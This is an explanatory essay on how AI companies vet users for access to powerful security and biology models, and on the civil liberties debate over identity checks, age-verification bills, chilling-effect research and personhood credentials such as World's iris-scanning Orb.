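Vetting determines which safeguards apply to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, as are their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic sells Fable, which has strict safeguards, to everyone and reserves Mythos, which has looser ones, for vetted users in security and the life sciences. When Fable's filters catch a risky security task, they usually pass it to one of Anthropic's weaker Opus models. The current tiers for security work come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, last updated in October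 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the applicant shows | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, a description of the security work, protected logins | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus proof of professional testing work and background checks on staff | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
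| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The above, plus authority to test critical systems and an account of what the tier below prevents | Tests of systems such as power grids, aircraft software and bank transfers |

Applicants for the middle tier mostly have to show competence. An established testing firm can qualify with one recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm without such a credit needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Under Bayes' rule, meeting these requirements changes the odds much more than providing a selfie does, because it takes time to build a record that outsiders can confirm.

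Organisations also protect their staff from some of the exposure. The applicant shows an ID, and an administrator then adds colleagues, for whom the employer vouches. A freelance researcher has no employer to vouch for them, so they must hand over their own ID and perhaps a selfie, and can reach only the lowest tier.

Anthropic continues to monitor members after approving them. By default, they must let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service mostly cannot join yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of requests that the filters flag. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every tier.

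Anthropic also judges organisations on matters that have little to do with identity. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and describes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the top tier. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid with top-tier access therefore has to satisfy both.

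### Biology

Biology raises the same problem, since a question about how a virus infects cells can come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning to spread a disease. Fable 5.1 answers medical and basic questions, and its filters now stop 85 per cent fewer harmless questions than when Fable 5 launched. It passes research questions to Opus models. Scientists who need more can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives access to Mythos for professional research. Anthropic developed the program with the US government. The filters for other subjects stay in place.

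OpenAI offers several routes to access, mainly through institutions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires information about the organisation and its plans, in order to separate serious laboratories from "actors without a legitimate scientific need". Approved organisations can use the company's general models for life-science work. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, is available to approved organisations with business contracts, and academic laboratories at American universities can apply under a separate plan. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls before it grants special access.

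One reason to rely on institutions is that a university laboratory has safety officers, locked storage and colleagues who would notice a strange experiment. An AI company can ask about these safeguards, which a passport does not show. The drawback is that an unaffiliated scientist, or one at a small institute in a poor country, may have an honest purpose but no institution that OpenAI would recognise.

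### Google's programme

Google opened its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners. The program provides them with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws, and CodeMender, a tool that writes and tests the repairs. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account teams.

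Google asks more about the organisation than about any individual in it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant organisation's security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may give access only to their own security staff and cannot share or resell it. They must also keep track of who uses it and protect each person's login against phishing. Employees may therefore never show Google an ID, but their employer has to track their use.

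Any Google Cloud customer outside the programme can also run CodeMender, but with publicly available models rather than the specialised one. Similarly, Anthropic has put Mythos, its strongest model, into Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. If customers cannot steer the model or see its raw output, they can get their software repaired but cannot ask for an attack, so the company has less reason to investigate each of them. Such a product is more limited than open access to the model, and would frustrate a researcher who wants to try a new idea.

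### What governments ask for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause very large harms, its chapter on safety and security includes staged access among its examples of safeguards. A developer might first open the API only to vetted users, then widen access as it learns from monitoring. The code does not specify how to vet users, so a developer could follow it by approving hospitals and universities as organisations, without collecting passports from their staff.

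On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived by letter at 5.21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

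Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the restrictions.

An identity check at sign-up would not necessarily have solved this. Anthropic accepts driving licences, and an American licence usually does not show whether its holder is a citizen. To cut off only the users covered by such an order, a company would have to record every user's nationality in advance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. The order did not require Anthropic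 to verify its users, but it gave every AI company a reason to start, because without verification a similar order would make it lose all of a model's customers at once.

### Checking everyone or checking some

A company can verify everyone who opens an account, or only users who want a capability it considers risky. Trusted access programmes take the second approach, so they check far fewer people. In April, OpenAI spoke of thousands of verified individuals. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom would have had to provide a document under a universal check.

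BlueDot Impact points out that many people now use AI as a therapist or close friend, and that attaching a legal name to those conversations could do a lot of harm. But people rarely need a model that can write exploits for this kind of conversation. A tiered design would require a passport from someone who wants to attack a test server, but not from someone who wants to talk about a divorce.

That separation is less clean if a person uses one account for both security work and private matters. They can keep a separate account for security work, which Anthropic's system makes fairly natural because approval applies to one account and doesn't carry over to others. OpenAI limits how many accounts a person can verify, but they can still use an unverified one for private matters. A company could make this much easier by recommending separate accounts to applicants.

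The best argument for checking everyone is that some misuse needs no special capability. People who write scam messages ask for ordinary text, and so do companies that train their own models on a rival's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic says often involves thousands of fake accounts. A universal check would reach these users, whom a check on exploit-writing would miss, and would also make bans last longer. But it would heavily burden everyone who does nothing wrong, and companies have other ways to find networks of fake accounts, such as looking for accounts that behave alike.

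Anthropic's integrity checks are a compromise between universal and tiered verification. Because they can target accounts that look suspicious, they affect fewer people than a universal check and cover more kinds of misuse than a tiered one. But users cannot know in advance what will trigger a request for their passport. Unlike a researcher who chooses to be checked by applying for Red Team Access, someone asked halfway through a project must comply or risk losing the work.

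### The companies' commercial reasons

Customer checks also protect the companies' business from distillation, which lets a competitor copy an expensive model cheaply. Anthropic describes distillation as a safety risk because the copy may lack safeguards. This is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to stop distillation even if the copies were safe.

Identity checks also help enforce geographic limits. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries and does not offer Daybreak in every region. An engineer from an unsupported country fails at the first step, even with good evidence of defensive work. Some of these limits come from sanctions and export law, and others from the companies' own decisions about where to do business.

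Access to these models is also valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for AI companies to control their strongest security models while making money from them, and says the companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm with GPT-6 Cyber has an advantage over one without it. Individuals need a paid plan to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google takes applications through its cloud sales channel, though OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees approval.

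The bans on resale serve both purposes. OpenAI forbids approved customers from passing Daybreak on to anyone else. Without this rule, one vetted company could give thousands of unvetted people access to the model, bypassing the check. The rule also prevents a customer from building a rival security product on the model. Anthropic reviews such products one at a time and has not yet opened applications for products that let customers instruct the model freely.

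A mixed motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask what each check is for. Anthropic's Red Team tier has a good safety justification, because the capability is plainly dangerous, the evidence bears on whether the applicant will misuse it, and the company turns away customers who would pay. OpenAI's general verification is harder to defend on the same grounds, because the company ties it to products and features rather than to a stated danger.

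## The civil liberties case against tying AI use to a legal name

AI companies defend customer checks mainly by pointing to the attackers they might stop. Civil liberties groups are more concerned with everyone else who has to pass the check, especially people with lawful questions that they would rather not ask under their own name. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- People now ask AI systems things they once looked up alone or told someone in confidence.
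- A record that ties these questions to a legal name deters people from asking them.
- The people with most to fear from exposure stop asking first.
- The harm occurs even if nobody ever reads the record.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has made this case at greatest length. Fight for the Future's *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026) makes it most bluntly, predicting "the death of online anonymity". NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, joined both groups in a letter to the Senate in April 2026. All three were writing about age checks, because Congress has been debating them.

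### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, the bill that drew the fullest objections, would keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It aims to protect children rather than to prevent cyberattacks or other misuse. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after talking to chatbots watched the committee vote, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The bill is relevant here because companies can identify minors only by checking adults too.

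Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with 19 co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both versions.

| | October 2025 version | Version reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Every user of an AI chatbot | Every user of an AI companion |
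| Accepted proof | Government ID or another reliable, commercially reasonable method | Also age information from a bank, an app store or a device's operating system |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |

When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts and unfreeze each one only after checking that its owner is an adult. They would have to repeat the check "periodically". Ticking a box or typing a birth date would not be enough. Companies could collect only the data needed for the check, could not share or sell it, and could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary.

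The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique by the think tank ITIF. Two House members introduced a companion bill on the day of the committee vote. In November, Hawley was also pursuing child safety through the annual defence bill, but Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) describes a different measure there, about lawsuits against platforms.

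Some of the best-known objections apply only to the first version of the bill. Fight for the Future warned that anyone who ran a blog with a comment section might have to check IDs, and EFF warned that a pupil might be shut out of a homework tool. EFF has since acknowledged that the narrower bill addresses some of its broadest concerns. Other objections are to requirements that neither version contains. NetChoice's *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots*, for example, claims that users would have to verify themselves each time they used a service.

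EFF's main remaining complaint is that the accepted proofs can be traced to a real identity. A passport or a bank account can be, but the bill also allows any other commercially reasonable method, which could include software that estimates age from a face without asking for a name. EFF objects to that too. Its analyst Joe Mullin told Transformer, for *Child safety vs privacy*, that every form of age verification invades privacy.

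The definition of a companion is a more serious problem. It covers a chatbot that simulates an emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". EFF worries that this could include customer service bots that sympathise with a caller. A general assistant that comforts someone whose marriage is ending seems more likely to qualify. If so, the bill would require proof of age for the kind of conversation people most want to keep private, and a company facing a $250,000 penalty might check all its users to be safe.

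An age check only needs to establish whether a user is old enough, while a check against misuse usually identifies the user. The argument about named records therefore applies more strongly to the passport checks that OpenAI and Anthropic already run than to the bill that prompted it, though the bill would affect far more people.

### What people used to look up or confide

Fight for the Future argues that chatbots may overtake search engines as the main way people find information. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to a Senate committee, compares a teenager's question to an AI assistant with borrowing a library book or searching Google. The law requires a parent's permission for neither, and EFF sees no reason to treat the question differently when an AI answers it.

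Many people now take personal matters to chatbots. About half of American adults and 64 per cent of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), which adds that many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a large sample of messages without any person reading them. About 24 per cent sought information, and 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending some 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so the smaller share comes to about 340 million messages a week.

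The past was a little less private than this comparison implies, since Google has logged searches for decades, often under an account. Library records and therapy sessions are better examples of past privacy, because most American states protect the confidentiality of library records and courts recognise a privilege for conversations with a psychotherapist. Someone who takes the same question to a chatbot gives up that protection with or without an identity check.

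A chatbot log can also be more revealing than a search history. A person might search for "divorce lawyer Leeds" but tell a chatbot about the affair, the savings account and the children.

### Evidence that records deter

EFF warns that with verification, every chatbot conversation could be linked to a verified identity. Fight for the Future expects self-censorship "at best". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made a similar prediction about the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety measures that the House passed by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The ACLU's *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026) argues that even adults who can prove their age may stay away for fear that a breach will expose their browsing.

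Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is difficult to measure because questions people decide not to ask leave no record. The best-known attempt, Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), compared monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The articles covered subjects such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, chosen from a list of terms the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before the disclosures, then fell by more than a quarter, to about 2.2 million, within two months. The earlier upward trend also reversed. Traffic to articles about American security agencies, which Penney used for comparison, fell much less.

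The timing and the comparison make a chilling effect plausible, but page views don't record who stayed away or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised page views shortly before the disclosures.

Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a smaller effect with a broader method. They asked people to rate search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government, then tracked Google searches for those terms in the United States and its main trading partners. Searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by roughly 5 per cent after the disclosures. The difference between the two results is a good reason not to apply either percentage to chatbots.

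In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to voice opinions they thought unpopular, but mainly those who considered the monitoring justified. This experiment is better evidence of cause than observational data, though it tested willingness to speak in front of others rather than to ask a chatbot a question in private.

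All this research concerns government surveillance, but an AI company's customer shows a passport to a business. Age checks on pornography sites are closer in that respect. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared American states that had passed laws requiring these checks with a weighted mix of states that had not. Google searches for Pornhub, the largest site that followed the laws, fell by 51 per cent. Searches for a large rival that ignored them rose by 48 per cent, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24 per cent. The 51 per cent figure overstates the reluctance to show ID, because Pornhub had blocked visitors from most of these states.

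Lang and colleagues' results suggest that many people who meet a check go elsewhere. For AI, this weakens the claim that checks silence people, but it creates a safety problem because people who avoid a checked chatbot may take the same questions to a service with weaker safeguards. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, by researchers at New York University's CSMaP, lists both such changes in behaviour and chilling effects as reasons to be sceptical of age checks on chatbots.

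### Who would stop first

EFF names activists, dissidents, trans people, undocumented migrants and survivors of abuse as groups who often avoid systems that force them to identify themselves. The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a person asks a question only if

value of the answer > perceived chance of exposure × cost of exposure

A student and a woman hiding from a violent former partner both put the chance of exposure at 1 in 1,000 and value an AI's answer at $20. Exposure would embarrass the student, who would pay $1,000 to avoid it. The student's expected cost is $1, so the student asks. The woman would pay $1,000,000 to avoid being found, so her expected cost is $1,000 and she doesn't ask.

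But the two are unlikely to value the answer equally. If the woman wants to know how to get a protective order, the answer may matter far more to her than the risk. People in danger often have the most to gain from asking as well as the most to lose, so they may not be the first to stop. The questions most likely to go unasked are probably those of modest value to people at high risk, such as whether an odd symptom is worth mentioning to a doctor.

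There is little direct evidence about these groups. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports a survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, about 62 per cent of whom said they would be less likely to write about certain topics online if they knew the government was watching. Women and younger people reported stronger effects. The questions were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when they actually need information.

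The argument is stronger for people who cannot pass a check at all, because they lose access even if they have nothing to hide. The ACLU points to adults without valid identification and adults who struggle with the technology, and EFF says that millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank. People with valid documents can also be rejected. The NIST guidelines allow a face match to wrongly reject at most one rightful owner in 100, and at that rate, 10,000 out of a million genuine applicants would fail on the first attempt.

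### If nobody reads the record

The inequality above uses the perceived chance of exposure, not the real one. Someone who believes that an employer or the police could read her questions will hold back even if the company deletes them unread. So the claim that harm can occur without anyone reading the questions is sound wherever people are in fact deterred.

If, as civil liberties groups argue, people avoid AI services because they believe they can be identified, then the groups' own alarming descriptions of identity checks can also deter people, including from services whose records are safe. The argument also suggests a remedy that EFF tends to dismiss, which is to give users good reason to believe that a company cannot connect their names to their questions.

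Privacy groups disagree about how far better rules can help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reports in *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026) that it and two other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission for stronger standards on age-check data, which implies that some checks could be acceptable. When the commission published its policy on age verification, EPIC welcomed the requirement that companies guard against misuse of the data, while EFF's David Greene said that collecting the data creates the threats that children's privacy law is meant to address. EPIC supports and EFF opposes the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill on how AI companies treat young users' data.

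EPIC's approach seems more useful for comparing identity checks, because it distinguishes a company that deletes a passport image the same day from one that keeps it for three years. But ordinary users rarely know which kind of company they are dealing with. Better rules would reduce the danger from breaches immediately, but would reduce deterrence only as people came to trust the rules.

### Anonymity in American law

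American law protects anonymous speech from the government. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them unsigned, and the state's elections commission fined her $100, according to the Federal Election Commission. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". Justice Scalia objected in his dissent that every state except California had some law restricting anonymous campaign literature.

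*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is a closer match than McIntyre's case, since McIntyre was addressing the public and a chatbot user is asking a question. A federal law made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because people would hesitate to ask officially for such material, even if nobody misused the cards.

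Courts are less receptive to free speech challenges when the government only watches people. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over the army's monitoring of civilians, and the Supreme Court held that feeling deterred by the programme's existence did not entitle them to sue. A law that made every chatbot user show a passport would look more like *Lamont*, because it would require each person to do something before receiving information.

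The U.S. Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* made such laws easier to defend. Texas requires websites to check visitors' ages if at least a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). It accepted that a check burdens adults, who have a right to see the material, but held that they have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". Because the Court treated the burden as a side effect of keeping the material from children, it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The adult industry wanted a stricter test, which would have required Texas to use the least restrictive means available.

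The decision rests on states' existing power to forbid minors this material. NetChoice therefore calls the ruling narrow, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, says legislatures should not read it as unlimited permission to set age limits on speech. Their reading is the better one for ordinary chatbot use, because a 15-year-old may lawfully read most of what a chatbot writes. The outcome is harder to predict for a law that required identification only from people who want working attack code. The government would argue that it was regulating a dangerous tool and, much as Texas did, that any burden on speech was incidental. Security researchers would answer that they regularly and lawfully publish such code.

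The US Constitution only weakly protects records held by companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dial, because they gave that information to a company. The Court made an exception for long-term location records from mobile phones in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Under the Stored Communications Act, the government usually needs a warrant to get the contents of messages from an online service, but it can get a subscriber's name and address with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval. Identity checks make the names and addresses available this way more accurate.

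### A private company's right to ask

The First Amendment restrains governments. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies and don't have to offer anonymous access, just as a hotel may ask its guests for ID. This is an almost conclusive legal reply to civil liberties groups when a company chooses to run the checks. It is less persuasive about harm, because a user who is deterred by an ID check goes without the AI's answer whether the check was the company's choice or required by statute.

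How much the loss matters depends on the alternatives. If one chatbot requires a passport and five others don't, few people lose much. If every leading company requires one, a person who wants to stay anonymous can still download an open-weight model and run it without an account, but that takes some skill and, for the better models, expensive hardware. If companies check customers' identities because a government has told them to, the constitutional question arises again.

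### Users who have already given a name

Many users have already told the company who they are. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University, observes that people may see less need for anonymity in an age check if they already have to identify themselves to use the service. A passport therefore adds little to what the company knows about a subscriber who pays by card.

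The Wikipedia study suggests that this reply is incomplete. Wikipedia's readers were no easier to trace in July 2013 than in May, but by July they had read about surveillance. Similarly, a request for a passport may deter a paying customer by reminding her of an existing link, even though the company learns almost nothing new. Whether that counts as harm is debatable, since she now understands her position more accurately. The reply also does not cover people with free accounts under invented names.

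### Checks on a few capabilities

The strongest answer from defenders of trusted access is that the checks are narrow and leave private conversations alone. Nearly everything the civil liberties groups describe concerns ordinary questions. NetChoice and Fight for the Future targeted the GUARD Act partly because its first version would have covered every chatbot, and EFF's concession about the second version implies that EFF also cares about scope.

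Some people who need a risky capability also need anonymity. A researcher who finds a flaw in the software of a powerful company, or of the government she lives under, may have good reason not to leave her passport with a third party. Few people are in this position, but their work protects many others. The programmes give them access only if they identify themselves or an employer vouches for them.

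The answer also depends on companies keeping ordinary use free of identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do so today, though users cannot predict what triggers Anthropic's integrity checks. Publishing the grounds for these checks in more detail would help fraudsters somewhat, but it would also let someone with a private question know whether asking it could end their anonymity.

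## The case for proving that one is a person without saying who

Someone who runs 10,000 fake accounts does harm because each account passes for a different person. A forum that could tell the accounts belonged to one person could close them without learning who that person was. Some researchers therefore think AI companies and their critics both pay too much attention to names. In their view, online services mostly need to tell people from machines and limit how many accounts each person has, and neither task requires a passport.

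Adler and colleagues made this argument at length in August 2024, proposing a personhood credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. They feared that without it, services overwhelmed by AI-run accounts would turn to systems that link a person's legal identity to everything they do online.

### How a personhood credential works

A user gets a credential from an issuer, such as a government that offers one to everybody with a tax number. The issuer checks that she is a real person who has not already received one, and her phone stores the credential. When she later joins a forum, the phone proves to the forum that she holds a valid credential without showing which one.

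Adler and colleagues require each issuer to give a person at most one credential. Credentials must also expire, or holders must periodically confirm that they are the original owners, so that a stolen or sold credential soon stops working. The paper also requires "unlinkable pseudonymity", which means that the forum knows the user by one pseudonym, a dating site knows her by another, and neither can tell that both belong to the same person. The issuer never learns where she used the credential. This must hold even if the issuer and both services pool their records, which cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs are meant to ensure.

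The forum can still enforce its rules because it can recognise a credential that someone has already used there. It might limit each person to three accounts, or ban someone and refuse the same credential later.

The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or forge advanced cryptography, according to Adler and colleagues. The first limit helps only if getting a credential requires an offline step. An issuer that accepted a passport photo and a selfie over the internet would have the same weaknesses as the checks that AI companies already run.

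### Documents, bodies and acquaintances

Issuers have several ways to establish that an applicant is a new person. A government can rely on documents it has already issued, and British Columbia, Canada, offers a similar credential. Using existing documents is the easiest way to reach millions of people, but it leaves out anyone without papers.

An issuer can also use biometrics, which work for people without documents. But the issuer then has to store data derived from each person's body to detect anyone who enrols twice, as a vendor that searches for duplicate faces does.

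Other systems use social ties. BrightID analyses who is connected to whom, and Proof of Humanity relies on people vouching for each other. Neither needs a passport or a scan, but Proof of Humanity had only about 17,000 members in 2022. The paper's co-authors disagree about which method is best.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of online life. But having several issuers loosens the limit on how many accounts one person can open. If a forum accepts four issuers, one person can open four accounts, which is still far fewer than 10,000, and someone the forum has banned can return three times.

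### Which harms it would reduce

The credential works best against abuse that depends on one actor posing as many people. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission during a consultation on internet regulation. If each comment had required a credential, the people behind the bots would have needed millions of human accomplices. The same limit would hamper a company that opens thousands of fake accounts to copy a rival's model. OpenAI could also use the credential to enforce its rule that a person may verify only one account, without OpenAI or its vendor seeing a passport.

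For AI agents, the credential would show that a real person is behind the software, and a service could suspend a person who let an agent cause harm. But the credential would not identify that person, so a victim would have nobody to sue. Adler and colleagues accept that some uses will need a fuller system for identifying agents and their owners.

A personhood credential does not stop a real person from asking a model for help with a weapon, because it shows only that a person is asking. The developer could ban the user afterwards, but one dangerous answer may be enough, and the police would have no name to start from. The credential also does not stop a fraudster from running a romance scam from a single account, or someone from imitating a celebrity. Adler and colleagues present it only as a remedy for deception at scale. It could replace many general account checks, but not the vetting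 that OpenAI and Anthropic do before they give anyone access to a model that writes exploits, because that vetting checks what the applicant does for a living.

### World and the Orb

The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it. Three of the 2024 paper's authors worked at OpenAI, though the authors say they do not endorse World's system. World's developer, Tools for Humanity, built a metal sphere called the Orb that photographs people's faces and irises. World launched commercially in July 2023 and gave its cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who signed up.

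World's European subsidiary is based in Bavaria, so the state's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), investigated World and described how it verifies users. The user installs an app, confirms that she is at least 18 and holds a code on her phone up to the Orb. Software in the Orb checks that she is a live person and is not wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern. The Orb then photographs her irises and converts the pattern into a string of zeros and ones called an iris code.

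World compares the new code with every earlier one by counting the positions at which they differ. Codes from two photographs of the same eye differ in a few positions, while codes from two different people differ in about half. Real codes are much longer, but in a ten-digit code, one difference would suggest a returning user and five would suggest a new one. If the user is new, World adds a public key for her to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, without her name or iris code. She uses the matching private key, which stays on her phone, to prove that she is one of the registered people.

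Until May 2024, World stored the codes as plain text in a database. Since then it has split each code into pieces on separate servers, which can compare codes without reassembling them. In a simplified version, the code is 1011, one server holds the random string 0110, and another holds 1101. Each string alone reveals nothing about the code, but writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match gives back 1011.

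The protection depends on the servers' owners not combining their pieces. In 2024 the parties to the arrangement included World's own subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, whose contracts set a penalty for combining them. Biometric Update's *World pauses German operations for Orb update amid regulatory faceoff* reports that by July 2025 some of the servers were at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Universities are a better choice because they have less to gain from combining the pieces. World says the photographs themselves are encrypted and sent to the user's phone, and the Orb then deletes its copy.

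World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Its app passed 20 million users that December, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. The app is also a cryptocurrency wallet, so some users may never have been scanned by an Orb.

World now sells its checks to employers and financial firms. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that in October 2026 it launched tools for banks that combine tests for a live person with cryptographic credentials and also cover AI agents. A version for Zoom became available to all Zoom enterprise customers the same month. According to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, the Zoom version compares the Orb's photograph of the user's face, a new selfie and the video feed. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the user's picture,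 visible to everyone on the call.

World advertises this product by citing an employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. The badge would make that fraud harder, because a fraudster would have to show his own face. But colleagues on a work call already know each other's names, so the product has little to do with anonymity.

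### What the regulators objected to

Torpey reports that authorities in Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines issued orders against World despite its design. The table below lists these orders.

| Authority | What it ordered | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish data protection agency, March 2024 | A temporary halt to collecting and using data | Large-scale use of personal data, above all that of minors |
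| Hong Kong privacy commissioner, May 2024 | An end to scanning | Face and iris images were "unnecessary and excessive" |
| BayLDA, December 2024 | Deletion of stored codes and pieces, explicit consent, a way for users to erase their data | No sufficient legal basis for keeping the codes |
| Kenyan High Court, May 2025 | Deletion of biometric data collected in Kenya | World had obtained consent by offering WLD |
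| Philippine privacy commission, October 2025 | An end to the practices in question | Token rewards put "undue influence" on users |

The dispute in Germany was partly about whether an iris code without a name is personal data. The Worldcoin Foundation, which was then responsible for the data, argued that it was not, because the foundation stored no name with the code, outsiders had neither the camera nor the algorithm needed to reproduce the code, and the purpose was to establish that someone was a unique person, not which person. BayLDA disagreed and applied the stricter rules for biometric data. The regulator has the better argument, because a system that recognises a returning visitor has singled that person out, and anyone with access to an Orb and the stored codes could test whether a particular person had registered.

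The foundation asked users for consent to scan them, but claimed a "legitimate interest" in keeping their codes to compare with later arrivals. BayLDA ordered it to get explicit consent for that too. The foundation reasonably replied that this would defeat the purpose of the system. If users can withdraw consent and have their codes erased, someone who has been banned can visit an Orb again and return as a new person. But a system meant to prevent mass deception can probably tolerate this, because each new identity still requires a trip to an Orb.

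BayLDA attached penalty payments to its orders and may still impose a fine. The payments would total €440,000 if the foundation ignored every order. BayLDA left complaints about minors to separate proceedings, according to its *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). BayLDA's president, Michael Will, said that many parents in Spain and Portugal were asking for erasure, as quoted in DL News' *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin has ‘homework’ to do for GDPR compliance*.

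World appealed and could keep operating in the meantime. The case was still before a Bavarian court in July 2025. By then Will was more positive about the split codes. He told DL News that they count as anonymous as long as nobody can put the pieces together, and he planned to ask outside scientists to evaluate this.

Spain's National Court upheld the 2024 halt to Worldcoin and put data protection above the company's commercial interest, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). Worldcoin then made a binding promise to stay out of the country until the end of the year or the Bavarian decision. In January 2026, Tools for Humanity told the Spanish agency that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month. It had published the Orb's hardware design and planned to reward users with subscriptions and other benefits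 instead of tokens.

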